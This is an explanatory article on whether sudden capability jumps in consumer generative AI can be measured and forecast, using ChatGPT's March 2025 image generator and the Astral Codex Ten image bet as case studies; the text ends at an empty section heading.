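# Sudden capability jumps in consumer generative AI and whether they can be forecast

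## What counts as a sudden jump

A capability jump is a large rise, within one release or a few months, in what a generative AI tool can do. These tools produce text, images, music, video or computer code in response to a written request. The best known is ChatGPT, which the American company OpenAI released in November 2022. Most updates change little for users, but a few have each turned a tool that people tried once or twice for fun into one that they used every day. Researchers disagree about how often real jumps happen and whether anyone can predict them.

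Users and makers give conflicting accounts of sudden jumps. In February 2026 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy wrote that "coding agents basically didn't work before December and basically work since" (quoted in Willison, 2026). Coding agents are programs that write, run and correct code with little supervision. In January the programmer Simon Willison had traced the change to two models from late 2025, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5.

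The companies describe smoother progress. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* describes AI models as "growing in usefulness steadily over the years". In *The Gentle Singularity* (2025), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, granted that progress looks vertical when facing forward, but called it "one smooth curve". In a 2026 essay that Glenn Lockwood excerpts, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, described a "smooth, unyielding increase" behind the swings in public mood. These companies have a stake in the smooth account. OpenAI defends its policy of releasing each system and learning from it by arguing that the next system will not be wholly different. In *A response to OpenAI's "How we think about safety and alignment"*, MIRI, a non-profit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, calls OpenAI's messaging about pace confusing and asks what "continuous" means.

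Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) assumes that general AI abilities improve smoothly with computing power, data and research effort, but not necessarily with calendar time. If a company puts ten times the computing power into its next model, the model can fit this assumption exactly and still seem like a leap to a customer who last tried the product months earlier, because customers see only the releases. The assumption also concerns ability averaged over many tests, whereas users usually report on the one task they care about.

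### Capability, usefulness and adoption

Some of the conflict disappears when people specify what jumped. The jump may be in what a model can do, in whether that is good enough for a given task, or in how many people use it. The three often rise together, but each can change without the others.

A model's capability can jump without making it more useful. In mid-2024, Runway released the video model Gen-3. Ethan Mollick, who studies AI at the Wharton business school, tried it for his essay *Gradually, then Suddenly* (2024) and was struck by the realism of the first clip. A few months earlier, AI videos had shown melting limbs and shifting faces. But Mollick thought Gen-3 was a long way from replacing film-makers, because users had little control over the figures on screen and the process did not fit the way film crews work. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* offers the general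 explanation that when performance on one ability spikes, the others become the bottleneck.

Capability can also jump without changing adoption. When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it restricted the model to selected partners because of its skill at breaking into software, so the public could not use it. Milder cases are widespread. OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) described the gap between how most people use AI and what AI can do as "immense".

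An AI tool's usefulness can jump even when it gains little new capability. OpenAI's GPT-4 had included Code Interpreter, a feature that wrote and ran small programs, for more than a year when Anthropic added a similar feature, artifacts, to Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024. In an essay, Mollick judged Code Interpreter much more full-featured. But artifacts were quicker and easier to use, and Mollick found that this was enough to turn an income statement into a working dashboard in seconds and keep refining it. Ease of use may not explain the whole improvement, though, because Claude 3.5 Sonnet was also a new model and Mollick credited its accuracy too.

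Adoption can jump without any technical change. If a company moves a year-old image tool from its paid plan to its free one, the number of users may multiply in a week even though the model is the same. New software can also spread gradually even when anyone can copy it instantly. *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, from AI Impacts, a research group that looks to the history of technology for clues about AI, gives the example of a new audio player, which spreads gradually because everyone already has a player that is only slightly worse.

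### How to size a discontinuity

"Sudden" needs a yardstick. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* supplies one. A discontinuity is a rise well above the earlier trend of a stated measure, and its size is the number of years by which the progress came early:

size = (new value − last value) ÷ earlier yearly rate − years since the last value

If a measure has been rising 2 points a year and then gains 12 in one release, it has made six years of progress at once. If a year has passed since the previous measurement, one of those six years was expected, so the discontinuity is five years. Elapsed time is subtracted because a field that stands still for a century and then makes a century's worth of progress has only caught up with its earlier trend. AI Impacts counts a discontinuity as substantial from ten years and as large from a hundred, so it would not report this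 five-year one. It calls a discontinuity "robust" if the new point departs clearly from a well-established trend. If the earlier data were sparse or noisy, the trend line was not very reliable to begin with.

The size of a jump is easy to calculate, but deciding how to draw the earlier trend takes judgement. Suppose the measure in the toy case rose 1 point a year for eight years and then 6 points a year for two. At the ten-year average of 2 points a year, the 12-point release equals six years of progress. At the recent rate, it equals two. AI Impacts would normally switch to a faster trend only after two surprisingly quick steps in a row, which is a sensible rule but also a matter of judgement.

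In real cases, the estimated size of a jump can depend heavily on the trend assumed for earlier progress. *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), AI Impacts' survey of past technologies, puts the giant steamship *Great Eastern* about 400 years ahead of its time if earlier ship sizes grew exponentially, but only 11 or 13 years ahead if they followed a curve that steepens faster than an exponential. Estimates from the same researchers can also differ for what looks like the same event. In the record of the best chess programs, AI Impacts found a jump of a bit over five years in 2007, while its *Historic trends in chess AI* reports a four-year jump in 2008.

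The choice of measure matters as much. According to AI Impacts, nuclear weapons were about 7,000 years ahead of trend in explosive energy per unit of weight, but they brought no clear progress in explosive power per dollar. For an image generator, possible measures include the number of prompts it gets entirely right, the number of pictures a designer would accept without editing, the cost of each acceptable picture, and the number of users. A release might break the trend in one of these but not the others. Measures that start from zero don't help, because the first product of any kind would count as an infinitely large jump. AI Impacts excludes them and looks for a broader measure with earlier data.

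Mythos Preview, a recent model, shows both problems. Anthropic scored its models on an index that combines many standard tests, and the trend bent upwards at Mythos Preview. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of those scores, reports two estimates from Anthropic of the size of the bend. Progress sped up 1.86 times if the faster trend begins with Claude Opus 4.5, or 4.28 times if it begins one model later, with Opus 4.6. Anthropic wrote that the size of the bend "varies significantly" with the data and method. The evidence also differs by skill. In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, estimated that the model was about seven months ahead of trend at exploiting software flaws, with a plausible range of 3 to 13 months, but could not establish a comparable lead at finding them.

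These leads amount to months of progress, while AI Impacts looks for jumps of at least ten years. On the analysis's rough reading of Anthropic's chart, Mythos Preview gained about 8 points in two months, against an earlier pace of nearly 16 points a year. That gain equals about six months of progress at the earlier pace, or a lead of four months after subtracting the two that passed. A ten-year cut-off suits ships and bridges, but trend lines in generative AI are very steep and only a few years long, so a release can fall far below the cut-off and still change how people work.

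### The usefulness threshold

A usefulness threshold is the level of quality or reliability at which a tool becomes worth using for a given task. Mollick's example in *Gradually, then Suddenly* is the digital camera. Resolution improved with each generation while digital cameras remained a niche product. Once it reached roughly the quality of a typical Polaroid, digital cameras came to dominate the market within a couple of years. The market could shift this quickly without a jump in resolution because digital cameras had become about as good as the cameras people already owned.

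The threshold depends on the task, so a tool can be above it for some purposes and below it for others. Earlier in 2024, Mollick had tried to get GPT-4 to copy the data from an old chart, and it produced nonsense. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet later did this almost flawlessly, and Mollick decided to use AI for such work from then on.

Zhao explains why nobody notices a tool approaching a fixed standard. Its performance follows an S-curve. While it is far behind, it loses nearly every time, and years of improvement look like no change. This is easy to calculate in chess because the Elo rating system converts the gap between two players into an expected score. A program rated 800 points below a grandmaster should take about 1% of the points, and one rated 400 below should take about 9%. If the program gains 50 rating points a year, the long-run pace Zhao gives for chess engines, its expected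 score rises from 1% to 9% in the first eight years, to 50% in the next eight, and to 91% in eight more, even though its rating rises at a constant rate. Zhao warns that people in the early, flat part of the curve mistake a slow approach for a wide margin.

But an S-curve can be gradual. In this example, the rise from 9% to 91% takes sixteen years. (Zhao says grandmasters went from winning nine games in ten to losing nine in ten within a decade, which would require a rating gain of about 75 points a year.) A tool can change overnight in this way only if the underlying progress is fast, the releases are far apart, or the standard is unusually strict, as when a task has many parts and all of them must be right.

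Another weakness of thresholds as an explanation is that, after any surprise, somebody can say that a tool must have crossed one. The standard for cameras was visible in advance, but Mollick concedes that for AI it is often "a matter of experience and vibes". Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o scored about the same on many tests, yet many users still felt that one of them had crossed a threshold. Mollick suggests keeping an "impossibility list" of tasks that AI almost manages but cannot yet do, and trying them again on each new model. If the entries are dated, such a list is better evidence than people's recollections.

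### Three readings of a jump

When users report that a tool changed overnight, there are three main ways to read it.

- **A real break in capability.** The new model does far better than the earlier trend implied, on a measure that somebody was already tracking.
- **Steady progress across a threshold.** The underlying measure stays on trend, while the share of attempts good enough to use shoots up.
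- **Release timing, price or ease of access.** The ability already existed in a precursor, such as a laboratory demonstration or an expensive or awkward product, and a company then put it within easy reach.

The last of these is easy to overlook because it can produce striking graphs. After Mythos Preview appeared, the number of serious software flaws that 21 notable organisations recorded was 142% above the 2025 level in April 2026 and 262% above it in May. The rise may partly reflect spending rather than a leap in ability. Anthropic had committed up to $100 million in usage credits to the search, and Epoch AI points out that older models might have found many of the same flaws on the same budget. In curl, a heavily audited piece of software that other AI tools had already scanned, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw. Falling prices can have a similar effect. OpenAI estimated in 2025 that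 the cost of a given level of AI ability had been falling about 40-fold a year. At that rate, a job that costs $4 this year would cost 10 cents next year, and people may start giving it to AI even if the model has not improved.

These definitions can overlap, but each poses a different forecasting problem. Extending the old trend will not predict a break in capability. A threshold crossing can in principle be predicted from the trend and a good estimate of where the threshold lies. An access effect depends on what a company decides to release and how much it charges, and outsiders can find the precursor.

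### What a forecast must contain

Scoring a forecast requires an event, a date and a probability. Mollick's 2024 claim about AI film, "The threshold is closer than we think", has none of these in usable form, and no later development could count against it. Altman predicted in 2025 that 2026 would "likely" bring systems that can figure out novel insights. That forecast is easier to score because it has a date, but "likely" could mean 55% or 95%, and people can argue indefinitely over what is novel. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* gives roughly even odds that AI will be able to automate all AI research before 2028, if regulation or other constraints do not hold progress back much. This forecast has all three parts, but scoring it would still require deciding what counts as "all" AI research and whether constraints had held progress back much.

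A forecast includes a probability because a single outcome is weak evidence of a forecaster's accuracy. If an event given a 70% chance doesn't happen, the forecaster wasn't necessarily wrong. Over many such forecasts, about seven in ten of the events should happen. Calibration is how closely a forecaster's probabilities match how often the events actually happen.

### Two ways of making an image

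A change of method could plausibly cause a real break. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* says a new training technique could follow its own curve, starting well above the old one, but considers this unlikely.

To train a diffusion model, developers add random noise to real pictures, and the model learns to estimate what they added. To make a new picture, the model starts from pure noise and removes a little at each step, guided by the user's text. All parts of the picture sharpen together.

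An autoregressive model generates its output one piece at a time, basing each piece on those before it. Chatbots write this way, with each piece a word or word fragment. For images, developers convert pictures into sequences of coded pieces, and the model generates a new sequence in the same way, basing each piece on the request and the pieces already generated. Text and images can then share one sequence, so a single model can handle both.

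## ChatGPT's image generator of March 2025

On 25 March 2025 OpenAI replaced ChatGPT's image generator, DALL-E 3, with one that was part of GPT-4o, the language model that wrote ChatGPT's answers. DALL-E 3 was a separate diffusion model that ChatGPT had used since October 2023. Users made 700 million images with the new generator in its first week, by OpenAI's count. It also settled a long-running bet on compositionality in image generation, the ability to get every object, attribute and relation in a prompt right at once.

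### Before and after

Before the release, a ChatGPT user who asked for a poster would probably get an attractive picture with garbled lettering. In 2024, The Decoder's *DALL-E 4 could be much better than DALL-E 3* described DALL-E 3 and its rival Midjourney as barely able to display text. Requests with several parts went wrong too. OpenAI's research lead Gabriel Goh said in Robison's Verge report, *OpenAI rolls out image generation powered by GPT-4o to ChatGPT*, that most image models start mixing up colours and shapes at around 5 to 8 objects. A weak model asked for a blue star and a red triangle might draw a red star and leave out the triangle.

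OpenAI's *Introducing 4o Image Generation* (2025) includes an image of New York street signs on a pole, with legible, invented rules about parking brooms, and a four-by-four grid of different objects, among them an orange cat in a black baseball cap. Users could also upload a photo and edit it through conversation. In one sequence, the model added a detective hat and a monocle to a photo of a cat, turned the picture into a video game scene, and then designed the game's menus.

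OpenAI chose these pictures and labelled many of them with the number of attempts. The first cat edits came from a single attempt, the grid was the best of 5, and a diagram of a vehicle with triangular wheels was the best of about 16. A model that succeeds a quarter of the time has about a 90% chance of succeeding at least once in eight tries. The examples therefore show that the model could do these things, but they are weak evidence of how often it did.

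Early users got good results with odd mistakes. Willison uploaded a selfie and asked the model to add a bear. The new image was recognisably him and the bear was convincing, but the model mangled the lettering on his T-shirt and gave him a second visible earbud.

Lettering is a good example of how small gains can add up to a sudden change. Goh pointed out to Robison that a typo in a small title can make the whole image unusable. If a model draws each word correctly 95% of the time and the errors are independent, a 20-word poster will have no errors in about 36% of attempts. At 99% per word, that rises to about 82%. These figures are only illustrative, but they show how Goh could describe the model to Robison as a "step change" and also say that the lettering had taken "many months of small improvements".

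### One model for words and pictures

With DALL-E 3, ChatGPT's language model wrote a prompt and passed it to the image model, which received no other information about the conversation. The newsletter Interconnects attributes some of the errors users saw to this separation between the two models.

GPT-4o had no such gap. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) describes the new generator as an autoregressive model embedded in ChatGPT, unlike the diffusion model DALL-E. OpenAI trained it on the "joint distribution" of online images and text, which means that it learned how likely any combination of words and picture pieces is. An autoregressive model breaks that probability into a chain:

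p(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ) = p(x₁) × p(x₂ | x₁) × … × p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

Each x is a piece of text or a piece of an image, and the bar means "given". The new abilities depend on what comes earlier in the sequence. Given a request, the model generates a matching picture, and given a photo and a request, it generates an altered photo. In a long conversation, the sequence includes all the earlier pictures and comments, so a character can keep the same face from one picture to the next.

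The same design may explain the improvements in lettering and in handling many objects. When the model draws the last square of a sixteen-object grid, it can use both the user's list and the fifteen objects it has already drawn. Goh told Robison that the autoregressive method could be the cause, but only as speculation.

OpenAI published little else about the design. One clue is a launch example, a generated photo of a whiteboard whose text OpenAI's staff wrote into the prompt. The board lists the pros and cons of modelling text, pixels and sound with one big transformer, the kind of network behind chatbots. One problem is that the amount of computation does not adapt to the content, so a patch of blank sky takes as much as a face. The proposed fixes are to compress the images and to add "a powerful decoder". A diagram in the corner shows tokens (the coded pieces) passing through a transformer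 and then diffusion to produce pixels. In this design, the autoregressive part sets the layout of the image, and a diffusion model turns that layout into a detailed picture.

*GPT-ImgEval* (Yan, Ye and colleagues, 2025) tested this idea from outside OpenAI. The main alternative was a model that first generates a small, blurry image and then predicts sharper and sharper versions of it, which would fit the animation ChatGPT displays while users wait. The researchers used the same prompts to generate 10,000 images with a model of this kind and 10,000 with a diffusion decoder, then trained a classifier to tell the two sets apart. The classifier consistently placed GPT-4o's images in the diffusion set. This is decent evidence, though the classifier had only two labels and would have assigned one of them even to images from a third design.

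There is less support for Yan and colleagues' second guess, that GPT-4o uses continuous values for its image pieces rather than a fixed set of codes. They based it partly on GPT-4o's inability to return an uploaded image unchanged. But in an interview for Orosz's *Building, launching, and scaling ChatGPT Images* (2025), ChatGPT's head of engineering, Sulman Choudhry, described a grid of discrete tokens. He said a decoder refines these into a clear picture over several passes, which is consistent with diffusion. OpenAI has never settled the matter, and according to The Next Web's *OpenAI's new image model reasons before it draws* (2026), it also declined to disclose the design of a later model, ChatGPT Images 2.0.

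The record of other autoregressive models makes it doubtful that the change of method caused the jump. Google had built one, Parti, in 2022, according to heise online's *Image generator from GPT-4o*. On one of the tests that Yan and colleagues used, the autoregressive model LlamaGen scored lower than every diffusion model in the comparison. On another, a small model called Orthus, which joins an autoregressive part to a diffusion decoder, scored at most 0.27, compared with GPT-4o's 0.80. In *An Empirical Study of GPT-4o Image Generation Capabilities*, Chen, Bai and colleagues (2025) suspect that much of the success came from the scale of the training data, the model and the computing power.

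### Three tests, three different jumps

GPT-ImgEval combines three existing tests. OpenAI did not yet offer programmers direct access to the image generator, so Yan and colleagues wrote scripts that typed each prompt into the ChatGPT website, opening a new window every time.

| Test | What the model must do | GPT-4o | Comparison scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenEval | Draw one or two kinds of object in the right number, colour and position | 0.84 | DALL-E 3: 0.67; Janus-Pro: 0.80; HiDream-I1: 0.83 |
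| Reason-Edit | Change a picture as a written instruction asks | 0.929 | SmartEdit: 0.572 |
| WISE | Draw something that the prompt describes only indirectly | 0.80 | FLUX.1-dev: 0.50 |

GenEval uses short prompts such as "a photo of a blue TV" or "a carrot left of an orange", and its overall score is the average over six categories. GPT-4o's largest gains over DALL-E 3 were in counting (from 0.47 to 0.85) and position (from 0.43 to 0.75). DALL-E 3 already scored 0.96 on single objects, which left very little room for improvement.

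The rise was close to the earlier trend. DALL-E 2, from April 2022, scored 0.52 and DALL-E 3, from October 2023, scored 0.67, a gain of 0.10 a year. Extending that line to March 2025 gives 0.81, and GPT-4o scored 0.84. By the AI Impacts formula, the discontinuity is about three months. Two points make a poor trend line, and progress on a scale that stops at 1 should slow near the top. But rivals' scores also suggest that the rise was close to trend. Janus-Pro, an open model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025, had reached 0.80, and HiDream-I1, released in April, reached 0.83.

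GPT-4o scored 0.61 on GenEval's test of attribute binding, which means giving each object its own colour. Janus-Pro scored 0.66 and HiDream-I1 scored 0.72, although OpenAI had advertised binding as a strength of GPT-4o. GenEval's prompts involve too few objects to test the claim about sixteen or twenty, and they don't cover paragraphs of text, edits or uploaded photos. A tool could therefore improve enormously at all of these without changing its GenEval score.

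Reason-Edit covers seven types of editing problem. Some require common sense, such as replacing the food that contains the most vitamins with an orange. In one case, the model had to turn a cat's reflection into a tiger without changing the real cat, and GPT-4o was the only model shown that succeeded. A GPT model grades how well each edit follows the instruction and preserves the rest of the picture.

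The 0.357 lead over SmartEdit is hard to convert into years, because the best score had stopped improving. GoT, a method published in March 2025, scored 0.561, slightly below SmartEdit's result from the year before. With no progress to extrapolate, the formula gives no meaningful answer, though the jump is obvious. GPT-4o's exact score deserves some caution, because Yan and colleagues warn that the grader tends to miss changes in a picture's dimensions and colour tone, mistakes that GPT-4o often makes.

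WISE tests whether an image model can use knowledge of the world. For example, the prompt "Octopus behavior when facing danger" should produce a picture that includes a cloud of ink. GPT-4o beat the best dedicated image model, FLUX.1-dev, in all six subject areas, including chemistry, where it scored 0.74 against 0.35. Across the whole test, Stable Diffusion 1.5, from 2022, scored 0.32 and FLUX.1-dev, from 2024, scored 0.50. If scores had kept rising at that pace, a model would have matched GPT-4o two to three years after its release.

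But the comparison with FLUX leaves out DALL-E 3, the model that GPT-4o replaced in ChatGPT. ChatGPT rewrote users' requests before passing them to DALL-E 3, and its language model could have used what it knew about octopuses to add the ink to the prompt. The improvement for ChatGPT's users was probably smaller than the gap between 0.50 and 0.80.

The three results differ mainly because the tests measure different abilities. Developers of image models had spent years on the simple scenes in GenEval, so the newest models had similar high scores. WISE and Reason-Edit require an understanding of language and pictures, which GPT-4o had from its training as a chatbot and most image models lacked. Small unified models also had little of it. Janus-Pro came within 0.04 of GPT-4o on GenEval, but its larger version scored only 0.35 on WISE.

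### Where it failed

Most of the failures researchers found concern precision. When Yan and colleagues asked GPT-4o to return an image unchanged, it still altered details, cropped the edges or shifted the proportions. ChatGPT had a brush for marking the area to edit, but the model still regenerated the entire picture. The design makes such changes likely, because the model predicts the edited picture as a new sequence based on the old one, and nothing forces it to copy the parts the user wanted to keep.

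Inconsistent editing affected images of people most. *AI image generation has arrived*, by Everything Is Remix, describes uploading a group photo and getting back a group of similar-looking strangers. It calls the tool powerful but reports "hopelessly messed-up images" in every session. OpenAI was still working on the problem in 2026, when its *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* listed more consistent editing among the improvements.

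Yan and colleagues also found a bias towards warm, yellowish colours, errors in Chinese signs, and distorted bodies in crowded scenes. The model sharpened pictures that were supposed to be blurry. In *Preliminary Explorations with GPT-4o(mni) Native Image Generation*, Cao, Zhou and colleagues (2025) found that it could produce only three image sizes, whatever the prompt specified. When they requested a map with five flat-coloured regions, the result looked right but contained 22,716 different colours. Scientific illustrations and mathematical plots often had factual errors, and the researchers concluded that the model was a long way from reliable professional use.

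These faults hardly mattered to someone making an invitation or a rough infographic, who could accept any good-looking picture with the right words in it. But a photographer who wanted to remove one object without changing anything else still needed other software.

### The precursors

OpenAI had publicly shown the model's ability to generate images ten months before the release. Its *Hello GPT-4o* (13 May 2024) announced that the model could output images as well as text and sound. It included pictures of a robot typing a diary, with several lines of clear text. In the next picture the robot tears the page in half, and the prompt specified that the words should stay legible. OpenAI released only the text output that day and promised to work on the rest "over the upcoming weeks and months".

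That same month OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, posted a GPT-4o image of a man writing on a chalkboard. According to HotHardware's *OpenAI President Shares The First Image Created By GPT-4o*, the writing was a question about the pros and cons of modelling text, pixels and sound with one big autoregressive transformer. The same question appears on the whiteboard of March 2025, along with an answer. HotHardware noticed an odd hand and inconsistent lighting but was amazed by the long, error-free text, and The Decoder judged that the image went beyond what existing models could do.

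Google followed a similar path and reached the public first. In December 2024 it gave early testers image output from its Gemini 2.0 Flash model, and Google's *The next chapter of the Gemini era for developers* promised a wider rollout the next year. On 12 March 2025, *Experiment with Gemini 2.0 Flash native image generation* (Kampf and Brichtova, 2025) announced that any developer could try it. The post listed almost the same strengths as OpenAI did thirteen days later: consistent characters, editing by conversation, knowledge of the world and long passages of text.

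However, GPT-4o's output seemed better than Gemini's, although Gemini was faster. Chen and colleagues compared the two models on a small number of cases, judging the results subjectively by eye. GPT-4o succeeded in ten of eleven cases of generating a picture from text, and Gemini in four. In six editing cases, GPT-4o succeeded in four, Gemini in one and the best specialised editor in none. Yan and colleagues had a similar impression. When they asked for a chair in a different colour, GPT-4o changed the colour, while Gemini sometimes changed the chair's shape or moved it.

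### What an observer could have predicted

Anyone who read OpenAI's May 2024 announcement could have predicted the new generator's main abilities, but the release date was much harder to predict. OpenAI's "weeks and months" became more than ten months, as Willison noted on launch day. By January 2025, when Google was promising a rollout within the year, a forecaster could reasonably have given high odds that at least one major chatbot would generate images itself by December.

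Nobody outside the companies could tell how reliable the model would be. OpenAI released pictures in May 2024 without saying how many attempts they took. The pictures would have looked the same whether the model succeeded nine times in ten, which is reliable enough for most uses, or once in fifty, which is not. OpenAI also did not disclose how fast the success rate was rising. Goh told Robison that the model had improved in small steps over months, but the public saw all of those improvements at once.

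Public benchmarks would have been an uneven guide to the new generator's abilities. The trend on GenEval pointed to a score of about 0.81, which was close to the actual result, but the test left out most of what users came to care about. The trend on Reason-Edit was flat and would have missed an enormous change. An observer would have done better to look at OpenAI's earlier sample image of a robot's diary and estimate when the company would release that capability.

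The number of users surprised even OpenAI's team, which had expected growth similar to what followed the launch of DALL-E 3. Choudhry told Orosz that the March 2025 launch was "orders of magnitude larger" than any the company had handled before.

### The first week

OpenAI planned to open the generator to paying subscribers first and to free users later the same day. Orosz reports that demand from subscribers was so high that the company delayed the free version and began a gradual rollout on 27 March. Usage then rose sharply in India, where the cricketer Sachin Tendulkar shared a picture of himself in the style of Studio Ghibli, the Japanese animation studio. People around the world were turning family photos into images in the same style.

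On 31 March, Altman posted that ChatGPT had added a million users in the previous hour. Engadget's *ChatGPT gained one million new users in an hour today* (2025) quotes him comparing this with the 2022 launch, when the first million took five days. OpenAI could not keep up with demand. *Sam Altman says 1 million people signed up for ChatGPT* (Morris, 2025) reported that the company temporarily withdrew the free access it had promised, and that Altman asked people to "please chill on generating images". Engineers spent several nights rebuilding the system so that free users' requests could wait in a queue until computers were available.

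The totals for the week are uncertain. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's image generation explodes with 700M creations in first week* quotes OpenAI's chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, as saying that over 130 million people had made more than 700 million images, or about five each. Orosz reports 100 million *new* users in the first week. That would average nearly 600,000 sign-ups an hour, in a week when Altman considered a single hour with a million worth announcing. The Jerusalem Post put weekly active users at a record 150 million, up only 5%, or about 7 million people, from the week before. These numbers can't all be correct counts of the same thing. Fortune (2025) reported in mid-April that the user base had doubled in a few weeks. The largest figures all come from OpenAI, which had good reason to publicise them.

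### Quality, free access and virality

Better image quality seems to have started the surge, which a lower price cannot explain on its own. ChatGPT's free users could already make three images a day with DALL-E 3, and an OpenAI spokesperson told Robison that the new model would have the same limit. The app did not change either. The first rush came from subscribers, who were paying both before and after the release.

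Kumar (2025) reported in *Google unveils Gemini 2.0 Flash AI image generation model* that developers could use Gemini's image output for free. Even so, Google's launch set off nothing like the rush to ChatGPT. Gemini's images were worse, and they were available only through developer tools, while OpenAI released its generator to an enormous existing audience. The comparison therefore cannot separate the effect of image quality from the effect of access.

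Free access seems to have determined how widely the generator was used, since traffic climbed steeply once OpenAI began to admit free users on 27 March. Virality best explains the record hour for sign-ups on 31 March, because the model was the same as on the first day and people had been sharing Ghibli pictures all week. However, the timing of demand is uncertain because OpenAI rationed access, and some of those who signed up on 31 March may have tried earlier and failed.

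The three causes also depended on each other. The Ghibli trend needed a model that could restyle an uploaded photo while keeping the people recognisable, a free version so that anyone who saw a friend's picture could make one, and a loophole in OpenAI's rules. OpenAI promised in its system card that the model would refuse to imitate living artists. Ghibli's co-founder Hayao Miyazaki was alive and working, but Fortune found that users could still copy the studio's style. If OpenAI had also blocked imitation of studios' styles, the same model might have drawn much less attention in its first week.

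The sign-ups are weak evidence that the generator had become useful for everyday work. OpenAI had promoted it for logos, diagrams and menus, but Orosz reported in May that Ghibli-style pictures were still among its most common uses.

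## The three-year bet on AI images

ChatGPT's new image generator settled a bet made in June 2022, two months after OpenAI announced DALL-E 2. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, had been trying to design stained-glass windows with DALL-E 2. When he asked for a woman in a library with a raven on her shoulder and a key in its mouth, one result was half human and half raven. Alexander guessed that a slightly better language model would fix most such errors, perhaps after a few months of research.

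A reader called Vitor disagreed. According to Astral Codex Ten's *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months* (2022), Vitor thought the errors came from the lack of any internal model of the world, and that language models had the same weakness and did well only when a request was vague. Vitor called the problem "AI-complete", meaning that solving it would require solving intelligence in general.

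They bet $100. On 1 June 2025, the best image model they could access would receive five prompts and make ten images for each. A prompt counted as met if at least one of its ten images had every detail right, and Alexander needed three of the five to win. If the two disagreed, the writer Gwern would judge.

| Scene | DALL-E 2, June 2022 | Imagen, September 2022 | DALL-E 3, January 2024 | Imagen 3, late 2024 | GPT-4o, June 2025 |
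|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stained glass: woman in a library, raven on her shoulder with a key in its mouth | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| Oil painting: man in a factory looking at a cat in a top hat | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Digital art: child riding a llama with a bell on its tail | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| 3D render: astronaut holding a fox that wears lipstick | No | No | No | No | Yes |
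| Pixel art: farmer in a cathedral with a red basketball | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| **Score** | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| **Judge** | Alexander | Surge AI, ten raters | Surge AI, five raters | Alexander | Alexander, confirmed by Gwern |

### Five rounds of judging

DALL-E 2 usually drew the requested things but combined them incorrectly, such as by putting lipstick on the astronaut instead of the fox. Alexander gave it no points, even for a picture that showed the farmer in front of the cathedral instead of inside it.

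Three months later, Alexander declared victory. Google's Imagen would not draw people, so he had replaced the humans in the prompts with robots. He judged three of its five scenes correct. He gave Parti, another Google model, two out of five, because it drew a third scene correctly only in its eleventh image and the limit was ten. Readers protested that he was too generous. Surge AI, a company that employs people to rate the output of AI models, then showed Imagen's pictures to ten raters. Nine accepted the best cat picture. They split evenly over whether a globe on the llama's rear was a bell on its tail, and none recognised the robot with the basketball as a farmer. Surge AI concluded that the bet should continue. In 2025, Vitor complained in the comments on Astral Codex Ten that Alexander had claimed the win without asking and that the two of them had never agreed to robots, though Alexander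 remembers that they had.

Edwin Chen of Surge AI ran the next round. In *DALL·E 3 and Midjourney Fail Astral Codex Ten's Image Generation Bet*, Chen (2024) reported that none of Midjourney's 50 images met its prompt, while DALL-E 3 met the cat and farmer prompts. Two of DALL-E 3's astronaut pictures came close, so Chen asked people who had not seen the prompt to describe them. They thought the fox in one picture was floating next to the astronaut, and someone mistook the supposed lipstick in the other for a cherry popping out of the fox's mouth. The test was strict but fair, since the bet required every detail to be right.

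The late-2024 score is the least certain. Alexander could not reach Chen, so he graded a set of Imagen 3 pictures himself and gave them a score of three. Another tester, using at most four images per prompt, gave Imagen 3 a score of four. Both rejected the raven picture, but the tester accepted the fox, while Alexander rejected it because he saw no lipstick on it. Either score would have won the bet six months early, but Alexander let the bet continue because no judge was available.

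Astral Codex Ten's *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* reports the final round. On 1 June 2025 a reader ran the prompts on GPT-4o, which got all five right on the first try. Gwern agreed that Alexander had won, and accepted the basketball as red because the whole picture had a yellow tint. Some readers still thought the ball was orange or the stained glass unconvincing, but Alexander would have won even without those two prompts. In his 8 July announcement, Alexander wrote that OpenAI had released the model in May, but OpenAI released it to the public on 25 March, almost ten weeks before the deadline.

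### Ten tries per prompt

Allowing ten tries makes the outcome very sensitive to small improvements. If one image is right with probability p, and the tries are independent, the chance that at least one of ten is right is:

1 − (1 − p)¹⁰

For five equally hard prompts, this gives the chance of meeting three or more:

| Chance that one image is right | At least one right in ten | At least three of five prompts met |
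|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | under 1% |
| 5% | 40% | 32% |
| 10% | 65% | 77% |
| 20% | 89% | 99% |

If p rises from 5% to 20%, Alexander goes from probably losing the bet to almost certainly winning it. A user who looks only at the first picture would notice a much smaller change, from being disappointed 19 times in 20 to 4 times in 5.

The real prompts varied in difficulty, however. In Chen's test, DALL-E 3 got the cat right in nine of ten images, the farmer in two and the other three scenes in none. That is 11 correct images out of 50, or 22%. A model with a 22% chance on every prompt would win the bet more than 99% of the time, but DALL-E 3 lost because nearly all its correct images were of the cat.

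The result of a single run also depends a lot on luck. If DALL-E 3 had a 5% chance per image of drawing each of the three failed scenes correctly, all thirty images would still have been wrong about 21% of the time. One correct image would have ended the bet in January 2024.

The choice of prompts mattered too. Marcus, Davis and Aaronson (2022), in *A very preliminary analysis of DALL-E 2*, had given the same model fourteen prompts that they deliberately made much harder than the ones people were showing off at the time. For five of the fourteen (36%), at least one of the ten images was fully right, though no prompt produced ten right images. DALL-E 2 passed none of the prompts in Alexander's set.

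### A steady climb or a late leap

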